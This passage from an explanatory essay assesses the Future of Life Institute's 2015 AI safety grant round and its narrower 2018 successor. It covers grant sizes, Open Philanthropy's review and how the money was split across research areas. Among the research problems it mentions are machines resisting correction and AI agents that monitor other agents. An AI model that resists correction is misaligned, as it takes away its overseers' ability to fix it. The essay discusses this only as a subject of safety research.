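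Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, moved further from safety research. FLI funded him to develop methods for calculating probabilities with guaranteed accuracy, which could, for example, make a self-driving car's estimate of whether a pedestrian will step into the road more reliable. He and his co-authors published several technical papers, and FLI funded him again in 2018. But he became best known for work on diffusion models, which generate images and other data, and he co-founded Inception, a company that builds language models using a similar approach. He kept some connection to safety by co-writing the 2023 paper on direct preference optimisation, a common method of training language models on people's choices between answers.

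These six are among the round's best-known winners, so they make it look more successful than a random sample would. Researchers seldom announce that they have stopped working on a subject, and no funder has published a count of how many of the 37 winners kept working on AI safety.

The round may also have affected the careers of people who helped run it. Daniel Dewey, who had handled much of the administration, was in charge of Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk by 2017. Open Philanthropy thought that taking part might have strengthened Dario Amodei's interest in safety, but it was not confident about this. If so, that effect could have mattered more than most of the grants, because Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

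### Open Philanthropy's count in 2017

Open Philanthropy's 2017 review contains the closest thing to an assessment of the whole round. It sorted 29 of the grants into groups without naming most of them, to avoid harming anyone's reputation. Eight of the grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and counts AI risk among its main causes.

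| Open Philanthropy's description | Grants | Likely without the 2015 round? |
|---|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 | No estimate |
| Promising enough that it might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy projects it probably would not have funded | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| Effective altruism groups or individuals | 8 | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
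| Rationality training | 2 | No estimate |
| Not described | 8 | No estimate |

By this count, the round clearly added research in nine cases, about a quarter of the total. If the four projects that were best for the field also depended on it, the figure rises to 13, about a third. Christiano, Evans and Grace probably belong among the eight effective altruism grants. If so, some of the round's most successful people were also among those most likely to have continued without it, though a grant could still have let them work faster or spend less time looking for money.

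One of the two training grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality for its workshop for AI students, and the other went to the center's summer programme. The Future of Life Institute's *Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community* gives the workshop's award as $111,757. Open Philanthropy later funded both organisations and thought the institute's grants to them were likely to be valuable.

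All these judgements are tentative, because Open Philanthropy had not examined the projects in depth and said it had low confidence in its view of which ones it would have funded. Dewey, who had helped to run the competition, did much of the assessment. That involvement would normally make a reviewer too kind, so his doubts about 14 of the grants are more credible.

Open Philanthropy looked more closely at the eight or so projects that would have fallen below the funding line without its contribution. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is a respectable result for the panel's weakest choices, and it suggests that FLI had not run out of good applicants. But a first-year report can show only whether a project is on course, and the grantees wrote these themselves.

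The review also found that FLI's year-by-year payments made it harder to build careers. Some grantees said that being paid this way made it difficult to plan research, hire people and get their universities to approve the plans. A professor could not be sure that the money would last long enough to support a doctoral student for several years. CHAI had five years of funding from Open Philanthropy, so it could offer students and staff more security.

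## The criticism that the money was small, spread thin and aimed at near-term problems

It was hard to build a career on an FLI grant because the money came one year at a time and many of the grants were too small to pay for even one full-time researcher.

### How small the grants were

Nick Bostrom's centre received $1.5 million of the $7 million shared among 37 winners. Going by the itemised awards in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the other 36 averaged about $145,000, or $48,000 a year if every project ran for three years. Some were shorter, so the true annual figure was a little higher. In 2017, Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of the projects lasted three years and had about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. It planned to look into the matter.

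An award of this size could pay for a professor's summer research or part of a student's time, but it could rarely bring in a new full-time researcher, which does more to build the field. The money went further outside universities. Katja Grace, for example, ran AI Impacts for a year on $49,310. FLI also limited overhead, the share universities take for buildings and administration, to 15% of each grant.

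Supporters can reply that the total was large for its time. Seb Farquhar, in estimates AI Impacts republished, put the whole field's 2014 spending at $1.75 million, all of it by MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The 2015 round was worth nearly four times that, so even spread over three years it provided more each year than the field had spent in 2014. That is a good answer to the complaint that the total was small, but it doesn't address whether FLI divided the money too finely. When Open Philanthropy set out to build up the field a year later, it gave a single centre, CHAI, more than four-fifths as much as FLI had given all 37 winners.

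Recent funders have made larger grants. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported that the British government's institute chose the teams from more than 800 applications. The average award was £450,000 (roughly $600,000), about four times the average for an FLI research project, or about three times after inflation. Even the 15 smaller projects that Britain's research agency ARIA is funding outside its main programmes can receive up to £500,000 each, according to its *Mathematics for Safe AI*.

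### Why FLI spread the money

The grants were small partly because Musk required FLI to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year. If the Oxford and Cambridge centre received $500,000 of that, $1.5 million was left for everyone else, enough for 25 projects at $60,000 a year or seven at $200,000.

The condition did not force FLI to choose the larger number. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy's advisers they were worried about a decision to lower the average grant so that more projects could go ahead. After the first stage, on the advice of its AI reviewers, FLI told finalists that bids under $100,000, its advertised minimum, were more likely to succeed. Ten of the 32 research projects received less than that, three of them between $98,400 and $99,750, which suggests that some applicants followed the advice. The other 22 received at least $100,000, so a lower bid was not required.

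Open Philanthropy thought in August 2015 that the advice might have done some harm. Finalists had to write a long proposal for a modest sum, and several told its staff that they were considering withdrawing. Those applicants stayed in, but Open Philanthropy suspected that others with strong proposals from leading institutions had withdrawn for the same reason. It thought this might partly explain why the winners included so little deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but it had no chance to check with the people who withdrew.

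Only two of the project summaries that FLI published mention deep learning. Fuxin Li of the Georgia Institute of Technology received $121,642 to study when a deep network will be wrong. Kaj Sotala received $20,000, the smallest award, to study whether such networks could learn moral concepts as people do. Together they received about 2% of the money.

### Where the money went

Sorted by the summaries that the Future of Life Institute published with the awards, the money divides roughly as follows.

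| Subject | Awards | Money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core alignment work | 8 | $1,221,739 | 18% |
| Reliability, verification and security | 9 | $1,560,394 | 23% |
| Law, research ethics, weapons and economics | 6 | $855,210 | 13% |
| Doubtful: machine ethics, policing and program-writing | 5 | $824,750 | 12% |
| Strategy and forecasting for advanced AI | 5 | $1,793,930 | 27% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |

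The core alignment projects include three on value learning, led by Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, and MIRI's $250,000 project under Benja Fallenstein. Fallenstein compared the MIRI project to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets, which gave later engineers an idealised equation long before anyone could build a rocket for space. One of MIRI's research problems was how to preserve a machine's goal when its model of the world changes. If programmers define the goal using one set of concepts and the machine later describes the world using another, it needs a way to identify the original goal in terms of the new concepts.

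Alex Aiken's project at Stanford is a clear case of general reliability research. He proposed a system that would write algorithms for updating beliefs on new evidence, along with formal proofs that the algorithms obeyed the laws of probability. In the summary reprinted on the Future of Life Institute's page *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*, he explained that AI programs depend on complicated mathematics and often seem to work tolerably well even when the code contains mistakes. Testing can therefore miss errors that a proof would rule out. But a program can update its beliefs perfectly and still pursue a goal that nobody wanted, so Aiken's $100,813 grant did not fund core alignment work.

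Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to define "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, a phrase diplomats were already using without agreeing on what it meant. Her team planned to produce a public database of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons and advice for international negotiations. She wrote that AI weapons were "a pressing issue now" and did not present the project as long-term research.

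The five projects in the doubtful row could reasonably be placed elsewhere. Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld all wanted to build ethical rules or judgements into AI systems, which might help with far more capable machines or might only improve how robots behave. Adrian Weller planned to study AI agents that police other agents. Long Ouyang wanted program-writing software to work out what its users mean, since existing tools often returned answers that met the literal request but were useless.

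If all five count as core alignment work, its share rises from 18% to 31%. Counting the entire centre instead would raise it from 18% to 41%. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes the centre's purpose as "policy and technical research", and the centre did support a paper on interrupting AI systems safely. But Bostrom's proposal was mainly about policy, so counting all of it would be too generous.

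By the same method, research that was clearly near-term received 36% of the money, or 48% if the doubtful projects are included. So the critics are right that much of the money went to near-term work, though probably not most of it. These figures may understate the near-term share, because applicants wrote the summaries for a competition that gave priority to advanced AI and had good reason to mention it.

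Farquhar defined the field broadly. His list of AI safety spending includes 34 of the 37 awards, though he put two of them, Conitzer's project and Michael Wooldridge's code of ethics for AI researchers, under a separate ethics heading. The other three awards, about 5% of the money, went to Roff's weapons project, Peter Asaro's study of legal liability, and Moshe Vardi's one-day summit on AI and work.

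No named critic appears to have published the argument that the 2015 round neglected core alignment work. One unsuccessful applicant complained online that the panel had funded nothing on containment (keeping a dangerous AI system confined), and none of the 37 summaries proposes work on it. The opposite criticism, that FLI wasted money on an exaggerated danger, also has no obvious author. Thomas Dietterich objected to alarming press coverage of the programme, but he welcomed the grants and held one himself. People who think the danger is exaggerated would presumably object most to the grants in the strategy row. Critics of the near-term focus might also dislike those grants because they include so little technical work.

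In 2015, Open Philanthropy noted a related worry that more attention to AI risk might lead governments to pass counterproductive regulation. On balance, it expected the grants to make such regulation less likely.

### Relabelled research and the case for breadth

Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the round, made the best-documented criticism of its direction. In its 2017 review, it wrote that it had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway, and so would not identify or solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. The review named no examples and gave no count, so it can't be used to estimate how much money FLI wasted.

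FLI had tried to prevent this by refusing to fund relabelled research, but the small grants may have undermined that rule. A professor who can't hire anyone with a grant of $60,000 a year will find it easier to add a safety question to an existing project than to start a new one.

André Platzer's $200,000 project at Carnegie Mellon shows how hard it is to tell the difference. Platzer had already built KeYmaera, a tool for proving that machines such as cars and aircraft will behave safely, and had used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. He told FLI that he wanted to extend the tool to machines controlled by AI and reduce the labour it required. The project openly continued earlier work. It also addressed a real safety problem, though a conventional funder might have paid for it.

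Open Philanthropy had defended the variety of projects in 2015. It thought the field was so young that it would be "premature" to be confident about which research would matter once AI became dangerous. It wanted people from different backgrounds to work on different parts of the problem, and was pleased that the proposals differed from one another and from earlier work on AI safety. It favoured some kinds of research, though with low confidence, including making AI systems transparent, helping them cope with unfamiliar situations, and getting them to recognise their own uncertainty. Its examples were the projects of Manuela Veloso, Dietterich and Stefano Ermon, which all fall under general reliability, so it did not regard such work as a distraction from advanced AI, its main concern.

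Breadth also let the panel back rival approaches to the same problem. An AI system that can rewrite itself might be required to do so only when it can prove that the new version is safe. If the new version will also act on proofs, the old one has to trust its successor's reasoning. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent and sufficiently powerful system of proof can prove its own consistency, so the machine may be unable to justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. FLI gave Ramana Kumar of Cambridge $36,750 to build simple agents that used partial solutions other researchers had proposed on paper.

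It also gave $196,650 to Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who thought the whole approach was mistaken. Steunebrink argued that proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world, and that finding a useful change that is also provably safe would take far too long. He proposed machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep only those that experience supports. In 2015 nobody could be sure which approach was better, so it was sensible to fund both.

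The defence has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't explain the grants for weapons policy or the economics of automation, which were not attempts to find a way to make advanced AI safe. Those grants need a different justification, such as the importance of the harms they addressed. Second, a varied set of projects is supposed to protect a funder against backing the wrong technology, but FLI put only about 2% of its money into projects specifically about deep learning, which became the dominant approach. That figure understates how much of the funded work applied to deep learning, because Percy Liang and several other grantees studied problems that affect any system that learns from data.

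### Which projects matter for current AI

Companies build current AI systems by training deep networks on enormous amounts of text and then adjusting them, partly using people's judgements. These systems are closer to the ones Li and Liang studied than to agents that reason from explicit rules. Li wanted networks to estimate how likely they were to be wrong, so that a robot could avoid a dangerous movement based on a bad prediction. Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago worked on AI systems' tendency to be most confident in unfamiliar situations, where people would be least sure. Both projects addressed problems that remain, since language models still give confident wrong answers.

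Value learning has become more important too, since developers now train models on people's preferences. Christiano asked how to oversee work too complicated for a person to judge unaided, and this question applies directly to AI agents that write long programs. Ouyang's project, "Democratizing Programming", also looks more relevant than its title suggests. He later helped lead OpenAI's work on training language models to follow instructions.

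Weller received $50,000 for a one-year study of agents that watch other agents and report suspicious behaviour, perhaps after setting traps for them. AI companies now use some models to monitor others in much this way. This suggests that the panel could recognise a useful idea early, though it doesn't show that Weller's project influenced the companies.

The value of the verification projects is harder to judge. A proof about a hand-designed algorithm covers only a small part of what can go wrong in a language model, whose behaviour comes mostly from training. But funders still support formal proof, and advances in AI have given it new uses. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a programme that has turned towards cybersecurity in response to those advances. In 2026 the programme invited teams to find the most ambitious security-critical systems they could verify with current methods.

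Whether a project looked near-term in 2015 is a poor guide to its relevance now. The problem of machines resisting correction remains, but MIRI's mathematical models of ideal agents are further from the way developers build AI today. MIRI's grant, the most plainly "core" of the large ones, may therefore have had less bearing on current systems than several of the reliability projects. Roff's subject has become more urgent as armed forces have adopted AI.

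### The narrower round in 2018

FLI restricted its second competition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) required applicants to address AGI directly or show that their work was "a necessary stepping stone" towards making it safe. In 2015, a near-term project had only needed to look like a first step. FLI also expected to spend about 70% of the money on computer science and related technical fields, up from half in its 2015 plan.

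The ten awards came to $2 million, again from Musk's original donation. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists grants from $78,289 to $276,000. The average was about $200,000, a third more than the average for a research project in 2015, so FLI concentrated its money slightly more. About a quarter went to two projects on the governance of AI and on incentives to keep safety agreements during a race to develop it. The technical awards included $276,000 for Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University to study how to control a theoretical all-purpose AI, and $100,000 for Ermon, who moved from calculating probabilities to value learning. None of the ten project titles concerns autonomous weapons, legal liability or jobs.

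FLI explained the change by saying that more institutions and funders had entered the field since 2015, many of them working on immediate or short-term issues, while AGI still received little money. It did not present the change as a correction, and its original plan for Musk's donation was also roughly a broad first round followed by a narrower one. Open Philanthropy seems to have thought FLI's competitions were worth continuing despite its doubts. According to a grant record on Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 in May 2017, a month after its critical review, mainly to run another call for technical research.

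Still, FLI's explanation partly supports the critics. By 2018 other funders were willing to pay for near-term work, and FLI thought its own money would do more good elsewhere. Some of the near-term projects it funded in 2015 could probably have waited for those funders, while the more speculative alignment projects had fewer other sources of money.
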